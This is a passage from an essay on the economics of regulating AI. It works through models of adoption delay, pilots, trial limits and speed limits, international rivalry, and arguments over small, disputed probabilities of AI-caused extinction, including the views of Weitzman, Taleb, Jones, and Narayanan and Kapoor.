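- *η* is the chance that a sector using the new technology cannot switch back, which they set at one half.

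In the first year, the chance of a disaster is therefore about 1% (0.2 × 0.05), and the chance that it traps a particular sector is about 0.5%. Each disaster-free year is mild evidence that none is coming, so *μ* falls at a rate of *λμ*(1 − *μ*) a year, to about 13% after 10 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

Let *O* be what a sector produces with the old technology, *N* what it would produce with the new one, and *d* the damage after a disaster as a multiple of *N*. The old technology grows at a rate *g* and the new one at a faster rate *G*, and people discount the future at a rate *ρ*. The sector should switch when

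*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*) + (*d* − 1) × *N* / (*ρ* − *G*)].

The left side is this year's gain from switching. The bracket on the right is the loss from being trapped: the sector permanently loses its old output, and the new technology does more damage than its output is worth. Multiplying the bracket by *μλη* gives the expected loss from a year's use.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set *g* at 2% and *ρ* at 4%, start the two technologies at the same quality, and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. If the damage would be twice a sector's output and the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, switching in year 20 would gain the sector 13 for every 100 that the old technology produces, but the expected loss is 27, so the sector should wait. By year 30, the gain is 20 and the expected loss is 18, so it should switch.

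On these figures, the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector. If it grows faster, at 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60. The faster technology enters its first sectors in about year 9 rather than year 18, because it overtakes the old one more quickly. But by year 30 it should have reached only 14% of sectors, compared with 29% for the slower one.

This happens because the damage grows with the technology. If people discount damage at 4% a year, being trapped for ever is as bad as 71 years of damage at today's level when damage grows at 2.6% a year, and as bad as 500 years when it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also means that delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's total benefit, because more of that benefit lies in the distant future.

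The 60-year figure depends heavily on how close 3.8% is to the 4% discount rate, and also on the assumption that damage grows in step with ability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) assumes damage of a fixed size instead. This reverses the result, so that the faster technology should spread faster, and both should spread much sooner than under the original assumption. The economists argue that growing damage is the more natural assumption for AI, since better models write more persuasive disinformation. That seems right for deliberate misuse but is less obvious for mistakes, because a more capable diagnostic system may make fewer of them.

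They also assume that people are neutral towards risk. That assumption is more reasonable for lost output than for human extinction, which the economist Charles Jones has modelled separately.

Firms left to themselves would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. If a firm bears damage of *c* times its output, the tax that corrects its decision is

*μλη* × (*d* − *c*) × *N* / (*ρ* − *G*),

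which is the expected damage that falls on everyone else. With *d* = 3, *c* = 1 and the slower technology, the tax begins at 71% of the sector's output and falls to 12% after 40 quiet years.

The right tax on AI differs between sectors, and a uniform tax can't change the order in which they adopt it. For example, disinformation might be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. The most dangerous sector would then be among the first to adopt AI under any uniform tax. A government could instead ban AI in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let the others decide for themselves.

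All of this assumes, as Acemoglu and Lensman state openly, that people learn about the disaster as time passes, however few of them use the technology. In the slower example, no sector uses it for 18 years, yet *μ* falls from 20% to 9% in that time. The assumption is reasonable for dangers that researchers can study before a technology has customers. OpenAI, for example, measured its models' hacking ability before releasing them. But a government would learn very little about what AI does to schools from 18 years in which no school used it.

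Their advice also depends on *η*. If every sector could switch back, *η* and the right side of the condition would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

### If only use brings the evidence

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a technology over two periods and assumes that people can discover its harm only through use. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period, but a harmful technology also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. For example, if half the hospitals use a harmful system, the chance of discovery is 50%.

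Let *b* be 1 and *d* be 4, and let a benefit in the second period count 0.9 times as much as the same benefit today (*β* = 0.9). If nobody could learn anything, full use would be worthwhile as long as the probability of harm, *μ*, was below *b* / *d*, or 25%.

Now suppose people learn through use and can stop if they discover a harm. Full use in the first period settles the question, so they continue in the second only if the technology is safe. The value of starting is

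*b* − *μd* + *β*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

This is positive when *μ* is below (1 + *β*)*b* / (*d* + *βb*), which is 1.9 / 4.9, or 39%. At a 30% probability of harm, for example, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. A government that would otherwise reject the technology should therefore adopt it everywhere at once, because the information gained in the first period is worth more than that period's expected loss.

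The January 2024 draft of the paper prints this threshold with a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow adoption at up to a 61% probability of harm. That doesn't follow from the payoff, which at 50% is 1 − 2 + 0.45, a loss of 0.55.

If nobody can stop using the technology once they have started, people should adopt it fully only when the probability of harm is at most 15%. Above that, they should start with only some of its possible uses. With the same payoffs, they should adopt about 69% of possible uses when the probability is 20%, and half when it is 25%. Partial adoption stops being worthwhile at about 29% (the draft gives 33%, where the payoff is already negative). So between 25% and 29%, even an irreversible technology is worth trying on a limited scale for what people would learn from it.

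Gans calls the alternative assumption, that evidence about AI arrives even if nobody uses it, "lab learning". A government then has no reason to adopt AI early to gain information. If adoption is reversible, the prospect of lab results does not affect how much the government should adopt now. If adoption is irreversible and the odds look good, that prospect is a reason to wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude.

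*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, points out that supporters of a pause therefore have to explain what people would learn during it. The summary gives misinformation, disrupted education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI in earnest. It leaves out existential risks, which is reasonable because it would be too dangerous to learn by experience whether a technology will kill everyone.

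The argument for learning quickly is also weaker when defences are good, because a country that has prepared for a harm gains less from discovering early whether it is real. In the example, at a 20% probability of harm, the information from full and reversible use is worth 0.54. If better security or retraining cut the damage from 4 to 2, that information would be worth 0.18.

### What a small pilot is worth

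A government can try a technology in a few places before allowing it everywhere. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. The value of these experiments depends on how much limited use reveals about the technology's harms.

The two-period release considered earlier had a 30% chance of harm, a benefit of 10 a period and a possible loss of 20. Waiting was worth 7 because people learned in the meantime whether the release would cause harm. If they can learn this only from use, waiting is worth 1, less than the 2 from irreversible release.

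Now suppose that a pilot starts with 10% of users, that they can't stop, and that their experience reveals whether the model is harmful. In the first period society gains a tenth of 1, or 0.1. In the second, there is a 70% chance that the model is benign and everyone uses it, which adds 7 to the expected gain. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful and the pilot's users, still stuck with it, suffer a loss of 2, which subtracts 0.6. The pilot is therefore worth 6.5, nearly as much as waiting for free information.

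If the chance of discovering harm equals the share of people using the model, the pilot has only a 10% chance of exposing a harmful model. If the pilot reveals no harm, the government allows the model everywhere. Under these assumptions, the pilot is worth 1.6.

| How people learn about the harm | Wait one period | 10% pilot | Irreversible release to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time or laboratory work reveals it | 7 | 6.5 | 2 |
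| Even a little use reveals it | 1 | 6.5 | 2 |
| The chance of discovery equals the share of users | 1 | 1.6 | 2 |

In the last case, the best plan is to start with about 58% of users, which is worth 3.0. A 10% pilot is better than immediate release to everyone if the pilot has more than a one-in-six chance of revealing the truth.

This arithmetic works for technologies that a government can introduce place by place, such as AI in hospitals or schools. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't limit them to 10% of the public. A pilot with a hosted model would be worth 7.1, since the developer could end it, but the pilot might not reveal misuse that depends on retraining the model or removing its filters.

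### Harms that a pilot would miss

A pilot works best for harms that affect individual users and appear soon after use, such as a wrong diagnosis. Even then, it can miss rare ones. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 users has a 90% chance of finding no cases. The same chatbot with 100 million users would harm about 1,000 people. Finding no cases in the pilot would show that the harm was uncommon, which is useful but isn't enough for a product with so many users.

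Other harms depend on how many people use the technology. A school that lets pupils write essays with AI can track their marks, but that won't show what happens when every job applicant has a perfect cover letter. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models a harm of this type. In the model, workers gain expertise by doing their jobs, and AI learns from shared data on their work. Someone who relies on AI produces more today but may learn less, and also lowers the quality of the data that everyone's AI depends on. No individual bears the loss in data quality, so people use AI too much. In the calibrated model, a highly skilled group exists alongside a low-skilled group that depends entirely on AI.

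A pilot in a few firms would barely change the common data, so it would miss this effect. It might detect a loss of skill among the firms' own workers, but only if it ran long enough. For example, a junior doctor who never learns to read a scan may seem competent until the AI system fails.

Small trials can also make a technology look worse than it is. Gans gives the example of AI in education, which makes assessment harder and may discourage students at first, but could later give them personal tutoring. A one-term trial would record the discouragement but miss the tutoring. He thinks laboratory tests are more reliable for products that behave much the same in use as in the test, such as medicines and building materials, and less reliable when the outcome depends on how people adapt.

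Deliberate misuse is also hard to study in a pilot, because the participants are seldom the people a government fears. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Vetted users can find out whether a model discovers software weaknesses, but not how many criminals would use it or for what. An attacker might also behave well during a trial and wait for the full release.

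Laboratory tests reveal more about these dangers than ordinary use does. The 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere, for example, arose in tests rather than in customers' use. Neither group of economic models fits this case well. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives without anyone giving anything up to get it, and Gans assumes that it requires adoption, but the developers running those tests learned from a few experiments that themselves did some damage.

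### Developers who expect less harm than the regulator

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the only proper way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him and examines who should decide how much to ship. A developer may be right that using AI reveals its risks and still release too much, because other people bear most of the harm and the developer may underestimate it.

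The usual economic remedy is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the damage it does to others. A tax charged after the damage occurs works like liability. Suppose a model would bring its developer $30 million. The regulator expects it to do $50 million of harm to other people, but the developer sincerely expects only $10 million. If the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects a $20 million profit and releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, the release has an expected net cost to society of $20 million.

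The regulator could instead charge $50 million in advance. The developer would then withhold the model regardless of its beliefs. But an advance tax works badly for setting the size of a trial. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and wants more people in it. To correct this, the regulator would need a tax that depends on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can't observe that, and if it asks, the developer has a reason to feign pessimism to pay less.

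Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend two decisions in place of a tax:

1. The regulator compares the expected benefits of the model with its expected harm. If the benefits are larger, anyone may use it at once. If not, the developer may run a trial with a limited number of users.
2. After the trial, the regulator looks at the results and either approves general release or requires the developer to withdraw the model.

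The limit on users works even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe. In the model, every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants at least as many users as the limit allows and runs a trial of exactly the permitted size. The limit also works when a company couldn't afford to pay for the damage, whereas a tax on actual harm would fail in that case.

The size of the trial depends on how quickly information accumulates. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few users reveal more than later ones. The chance of learning something is (*m* / *k*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of people in the trial, *k* is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and *α* is less than 1. If *k* is the whole population and *α* is one half, a trial with 10% of people has a 32% chance of teaching something, and one with 25% has a 50% chance.

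Suppose the model in the two-period example had a 50% chance of being harmful. One period of full use would then lose an expected 5, and learning the truth in time for the second period would gain an expected 5. Releasing the model to everyone and withdrawing it if it proved harmful would therefore have an expected net gain of zero. A trial with 25% of people would lose an expected 1.25 and have an even chance of revealing the truth in time, for an expected net gain of 1.25. No other trial size does better. A trial with 10% of people has an expected net gain of about 1.1, which suggests that a regulator loses little by choosing a somewhat smaller trial than the ideal one.

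The plan depends on the regulator's beliefs being accurate, because the economists measure welfare by what the regulator expects. If the regulator is too pessimistic, a limit that is optimal in the model will hold back a useful product, and a developer who is rightly more optimistic will have no way to prove it outside the trial. The economists accept that liability works better where developers know much more than regulators and the two sides broadly agree. Their result also applies to taxes charged at a constant rate per user. A tax that confiscated all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit would work just as well, but it would effectively be a limit.

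Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to liability. He considers two competing technologies whose harms emerge only through use, and finds that making companies pay after harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. A company that expects to pay for harm can weigh it against the technology's benefits, whereas a ban stops the technology even where the benefits are larger. But everyone in his model starts with the same estimate of the danger, an assumption Guerreiro and colleagues drop. Dropping it seems right for frontier models, since AI researchers publicly disagree about these risks. Gans's assumption is more realistic for a familiar harm such as fraud, where companies and regulators have similar data.

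The plan has a weakness when release is irreversible. Guerreiro and colleagues model that case by ignoring the second period, and conclude that the regulator should allow any release whose expected benefits at least equal its expected harm. But ignoring the second period leaves no chance to use a trial's results. With a 30% chance of harm, the regulator would approve an irreversible release worth 2, although a 10% pilot that revealed whether the harm was real would be worth 6.5. For a model that can't be recalled, it would be better to keep the trial small or reversible and delay only the irreversible step.

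### Raising the limit as evidence arrives

A regulator can choose a policy between a single trial and general release. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a developer that learns privately about its technology over time, and a regulator that doesn't know what the developer might learn or how fast. In their model, the policy with the best guaranteed result, however the learning turns out, imposes no additional tax on the developer up to a fixed quantity and then stops it completely.

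The free range lets the developer respond to bad news, since no tax or subsidy distorts its choice to continue or give up. The hard stop guards against a long series of slightly encouraging results, each just good enough to justify going on, which could lead the developer far beyond what the evidence supports. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the limit as it learns, so it needs the expertise to interpret the evidence.

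In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh (2026) considers the case where people can learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. He favours an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a developer may scale up a technology in a given period. Among policies with the same kind of guarantee, it is the only one a regulator can carry out without committing to it in advance, because the regulator would never want to abandon it partway through.

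Under a speed limit for AI in hospitals, the government might let 5% of hospitals start using a system, then double that share every six months unless serious problems appear. Every hospital could then use the system after two and a half years, much sooner than in Acemoglu and Lensman's example.

The limit on adoption may rise too far before the harm appears. If doctors' skills take two years to decline noticeably, 80% of hospitals will already have adopted the system when the first ones detect the problem. If the limit doubled every two years instead, the share would be only 10% at that point, but reaching every hospital would take ten years. A government therefore needs to estimate how long each harm takes to appear. It might reasonably let AI spread quickly in jobs where mistakes surface within days, and slowly where it could erode skills over years.

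### Rivalry between countries

These models concern one government that controls how fast a technology spreads. If another country releases a similar AI model first, the government's caution may achieve little. Guerreiro and colleagues consider international cooperation essential where harms cross borders, and they cite Lian and Schaab (2026) on how competition between countries shapes the incentives to regulate AI.

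To illustrate those incentives, suppose two countries each face the original figures from the two-period example, and publication by either exposes both. One period of laboratory work would reveal the truth. Each country gets 7 if both wait and 2 if both allow publication immediately. If only one allows it immediately, that country also takes business worth *k* from the other, so it gets 2 + *k* and the other gets 2 − *k*.

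When *k* is 3, a country that expects its rival to wait should also wait, because waiting yields 7 and publishing yields 5. If it expects the rival to publish, it should publish too, because publishing yields 2 and waiting yields −1. Both countries do best if both wait, so each mainly needs assurance that the other is waiting. Shared test results or inspections might be enough.

When *k* is 6, publishing is better whatever the rival does (8 against 7, or 2 against −4). Both countries therefore publish and get 2, although each would get 7 if neither published. Assuring each country that the other will hold back no longer helps, and an agreement has to penalize publishing enough to remove the advantage of going first. The change comes at *k* = 5. A government that says it can't slow down because of a rival is therefore making a claim about the size of the commercial or military prize, as well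 as about the rival's intentions.

The incentives are different for harms that stay within the adopting country, such as lost skills or dependence in schools. If people learn only from use, each country would like another to go first. A country that puts AI irreversibly into all its schools gets a payoff of 2, while a neighbour that watches for one period and adopts AI only if it succeeded there gets 7. If both wait, neither learns anything and each gets 1.

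Pilots would ease this problem if schools in the two countries are similar enough for one country to learn from the other's pilot. A country that runs an informative 10% pilot gets 6.5, so it gives up only 0.5 by going first.

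## Can a small and disputed probability of catastrophe guide policy?

A government worried about human extinction from AI cannot safely test for it in a pilot program, so it has to act on estimates of the probability, which range from almost zero to almost certain.

The usual argument for acting anyway is that the loss would be enormous. In the earlier break-even calculation, a large enough harm makes up for a very low probability. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a typical American figure of about $10 million for the value of preventing one death, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. A rule that cost $10 billion and removed half the danger would then break even at a probability of about 1 in 170,000, compared with 10% when the harm was $200 billion.

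Some people would accept far greater burdens on similar grounds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for worldwide coordination to halt the race towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its argument relies partly on personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20%.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

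AI or a warming climate could do anything from slight to total damage, so it is a simplification to speak of a single catastrophe with a single probability. The expected loss then depends on how fast the probability falls as the damage grows. Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a 10% chance, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it twenty times less likely. The expected losses are $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on, which add up to $200 million. If each tenfold increase makes the loss only five times less likely, the expected losses are $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and so on, and the total has no limit. Statisticians say that the second distribution has a *fat tail*.

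Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance itself produces fat tails. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists don't know how widely outcomes can vary, so they estimate it from a limited number of observations.
2. Allowing for error in that estimate turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed distribution.
3. The poorer people become, the more one extra unit of consumption is worth to them, without limit as consumption approaches zero.
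4. In the worst outcomes this value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". More data doesn't remove the problem, because no finite set of observations contains enough extreme events.

To get a usable number, Weitzman assumed that consumption can't fall below some minimum, which he derived from how much people value survival. Let *q* be the probability of a catastrophe that ends life and *V* the value of survival as a multiple of consumption. With a relative risk aversion of 2, people should give up a share *qV* / (1 + *qV*) of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. If *q* is 0.5% and *V* is 1,000, this share is 83%. If *V* is 100, roughly what studies find for an individual life, it is 33%. The answer depends heavily on the value of a whole civilisation, which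 nobody knows how to measure.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that fat tails alone don't produce the dismal theorem's result, because the tail must also be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. He imagines planners who consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. If including rarer earthquakes hardly changes the distance, the planners can safely ignore those below some probability. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, so no distance would be right.

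Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not consider whether policy can prevent the catastrophe. For example, if nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, the damage they would do is no reason to spend more on trying to deflect them.

His most damaging objection concerns the third step. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay even when the probability of impact is 1 in 100 billion billion, which no real society would do.

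Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds that only this last kind of objection succeeds. He extends the theorem to include policy choices and defends the fat tails, but agrees that Weitzman's welfare measure is unsuitable for catastrophes. A finite measure removes the infinity, but somebody still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society. Adding up individual preferences may not help, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total.

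Weitzman himself wondered whether his principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and admitted that he didn't know how much extra caution it justified. But he rejected setting small, imprecise probabilities to exactly zero. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the technical details.

That more modest claim survives the objections, but it raises the question of which improbable disasters deserve attention. Weitzman judged each by what people know about it. Records of asteroid orbits and past collisions show that a large impact is very unlikely. Genetically modified crops have no such record, but countless natural mutations have never produced a plant that overran the world. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes but did not analyse them. AI seems to lack both kinds of reassurance, which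 makes a catastrophe hard to rule out but does not make it likely.

### The ruin argument

Taleb and his co-authors reach a stronger conclusion by considering risks that people take repeatedly. A gambler who stakes his whole fortune on every bet will eventually lose it, even if the odds are good each time. If the chance of ruin is *r* a year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At 1% a year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A society that finds each year's risk reasonable can therefore end up with a total risk it would never have accepted.

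This assumes that the annual risk stays the same. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the total risk never exceeds 10%. The argument is therefore stronger against a continuing practice, such as releasing a more capable model every year without improving the safeguards, than against a dangerous transition that people have to get through only once.

Taleb and his co-authors also hold that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts for ever, so no benefit can justify a genuine risk of it. They don't apply this to every conceivable risk. For example, they treat natural variation as practically safe because life on Earth has survived billions of years of it. But they count genetically modified crops as a threat of ruin, while Weitzman thought that natural selection made such a disaster extremely unlikely. A government would have to judge how probable the disaster is to decide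 who is right, and Taleb and his co-authors hoped to make that judgement unnecessary.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones treats extinction as a large but finite loss and weighs it against the benefits of AI. In the simpler of the working paper's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of ending humanity.

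Another year of AI is worthwhile if the growth rate exceeds this chance multiplied by the value of a year of life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. An annual risk of 1% therefore costs 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. At 2%, the cost rises to 12%, so society should stop immediately.

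Even at 1%, society should stop eventually, because richer people value a year of life more. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under *log utility*, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would be 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses value faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. The poor have more to gain from extra consumption, so they would accept more risk than the rich.

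In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and in one version it also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which extends life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings faster growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
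| About 1 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk of extinction, because someone who already has plenty gains little from more. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. People who value life enough to fear extinction also value living longer, so the prospect of longer lives greatly raises the risk they would accept.

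The figures in the right-hand column depend on the strong assumption that AI will double human lifespans. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree.

The model's most important limitation for policy is that society must adopt AI now or never. If society could wait for safer AI, it would receive the same benefits later at a lower risk. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option to pause to his analysis. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, its results showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

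### What experts and forecasters estimate

Jones describes his annual risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The largest source of estimates that people actually hold is a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises the results and reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a similar question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the original question to 241 AI models from 33 developers.

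The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss another source, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In the tournament, AI experts and *superforecasters* (people who have proved good at predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to change one another's minds.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer | Spread |
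|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 0% to 100% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Three-quarters at 1% or below |
| Harvard audience, published in 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment if AI development is unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% | Mean 50.5% |
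| 241 AI models, 2026 | Same question as the 2023 researchers | About 10% | Not comparable with people |

The two newest results are the least informative about the danger. One comes from people who attended a talk on extinction, who are more likely to worry about it, and the other comes from AI models, which learn from what people have already written. The 2023 survey has a milder version of this problem, because only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who fear AI.

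Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio.

The way analysts combine such answers can matter as much as the answers. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1.4%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and calculates a risk of about 1.6% with a method that accounts for that spread. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected loss if both experts deserve equal trust. But nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate, so its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the more worried expert deserves that trust.

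### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, but human extinction by AI has no such *reference class*. The extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution are almost no evidence of whether people could lose control of AI.

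A forecaster can also deduce a probability from an accepted theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls with size. They can then use nuclear test data to calculate how large an impact it would take to destroy agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

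That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's good record on other questions makes their judgement of AI risk trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Evaluators would need about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other is better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another. They would therefore not notice a forecaster who turns one-in-a-million risks into 1% risks. There may be many such forecasters, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

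Their objection is also political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and people could reasonably reject a rule based on somebody's hunch. This seems right, but it is more an argument against false precision than against acting under uncertainty. Officials can justify a rule with evidence such as an AI system's measured ability to break into computers, without claiming to know the chance of extinction.

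Even a government that ignores the estimates makes an assumption about the danger when it decides whether to regulate. If it rejects the $10 billion rule described above, it acts as though the probability of catastrophe were below 1 in 170,000 or the rule would prevent less than half the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their essay that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader raises a related objection, that if nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to be confident about what would increase it.

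In a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher suggests starting with the decision and working out what probability would change it. The $10 billion rule is worth its cost at every median in the table. Suppose a worldwide halt also removed half the danger but cost Americans $34 trillion, or $100,000 each. It would break even at a 2% probability of catastrophe, which is above the superforecasters' median but below the tournament experts'. The disagreement between the two groups therefore affects whether the halt is justified, but not whether the rule is.

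Even the cheaper rule would fail if the superforecasters' 0.38% were a thousand times too high, which would make the true figure about 1 in 260,000. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, including ones that make society more resilient. Better protection against theft of a model's weights would meet this standard, since theft harms a company whether or not AI threatens humanity. But a policy chosen only because it is harmless if the risk is low may be far too weak if the risk is high.

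It is also unclear which probability the surveys measure. The calculation requires the probability of catastrophe without the rule, but a researcher who answers 5% may already expect governments to regulate. The magazine New Humanist reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years if governments don't regulate AI strongly. His figure is closer to what the calculation requires, but it is no better supported than the survey answers.

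### Could any fear justify any cost?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning from tiny probabilities to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If a large enough imagined loss outweighs everything else, someone can justify spending the whole national budget by describing a terrible enough disaster. Someone else can then describe a disaster that only unrestricted AI could prevent. If both losses are infinite, the calculation can't show which policy is better.

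A government could avoid this by valuing extinction at a very large but finite amount, so that ordinary needs outweigh a sufficiently improbable danger. This works better than ignoring every probability below some cut-off, because whether a risk falls below the cut-off depends on how people divide it up. If each of 1,000 projects has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, officials might ignore every one of them, even though together they create an annual risk of about 1%.

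Pascal's wager is a much better comparison for a one-in-a-trillion fear than for the AI debate. The superforecasters' median estimate is about 1 in 260, and ordinary safety rules guard against rarer events. Critics can still reply that an unsupported estimate of 1 in 260 deserves no more weight than one in a trillion. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the estimate has any support.

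### The cost of delay in lives

Delay can also kill people, by postponing cures. Jones assumes that AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which in a world of 8 billion people means 40 million fewer deaths a year. If such AI were ready, a one-year pause would result in 40 million more deaths. Lowering the probability of extinction by half a percentage point would save the same number of lives on average, so the pause would have to reduce the risk by more than that to be worthwhile.

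But AI seems unlikely to halve the death rate in its first year, since new medicines need trials and factories. If it prevented 5% of deaths instead of half, the pause would result in 4 million more deaths and would need to reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points to offset them. Counting future generations lowers the requirement further, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while they would still get the cures after a year's delay.

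A permanent ban is much harder to defend, because every later generation would go without the cures. In a version of Jones's model with unlimited consumption and a risk aversion of 2, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does nothing for longevity, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

Delaying AI may also bring catastrophic dangers, such as a natural pandemic that better AI could have stopped. The New Humanist article argues that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers that outlast the fear. It recommends laws that are limited in scope, reversible and open to challenge. But it also quotes Bengio's warning that the world had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long with AI.

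### What evidence would each side accept?

Taleb and his co-authors would restrict a technology that threatened ruin without waiting for a probability, and would lift the restriction only when its developers had shown that it was almost certainly safe. Weitzman asked for less, and would let analysts leave out the worst outcomes if they could explain why those outcomes didn't matter, for example by pointing to a long record of similar events or a natural limit on the damage.

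Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain how they reached an estimate and what evidence they used. They consider the 2022 tournament a good example of this, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only averages. They put more trust in forecasts of measurable events, such as how AI changes people's work, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also require less justification for less burdensome measures, such as preparing for job losses. To support restrictions on AI development, they would need a well-founded probability, which they think is possible in theory but don't expect soon.

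## Why do critics say such rules are premature?

Narayanan and Kapoor would want a well-founded estimate of how likely the feared harms are before accepting restrictions on AI development. Many critics would object to early rules even with such an estimate. They argue that these rules aim at the wrong thing, give up benefits people can already see, protect large companies from competition, duplicate existing law, and achieve little while other countries carry on developing AI.

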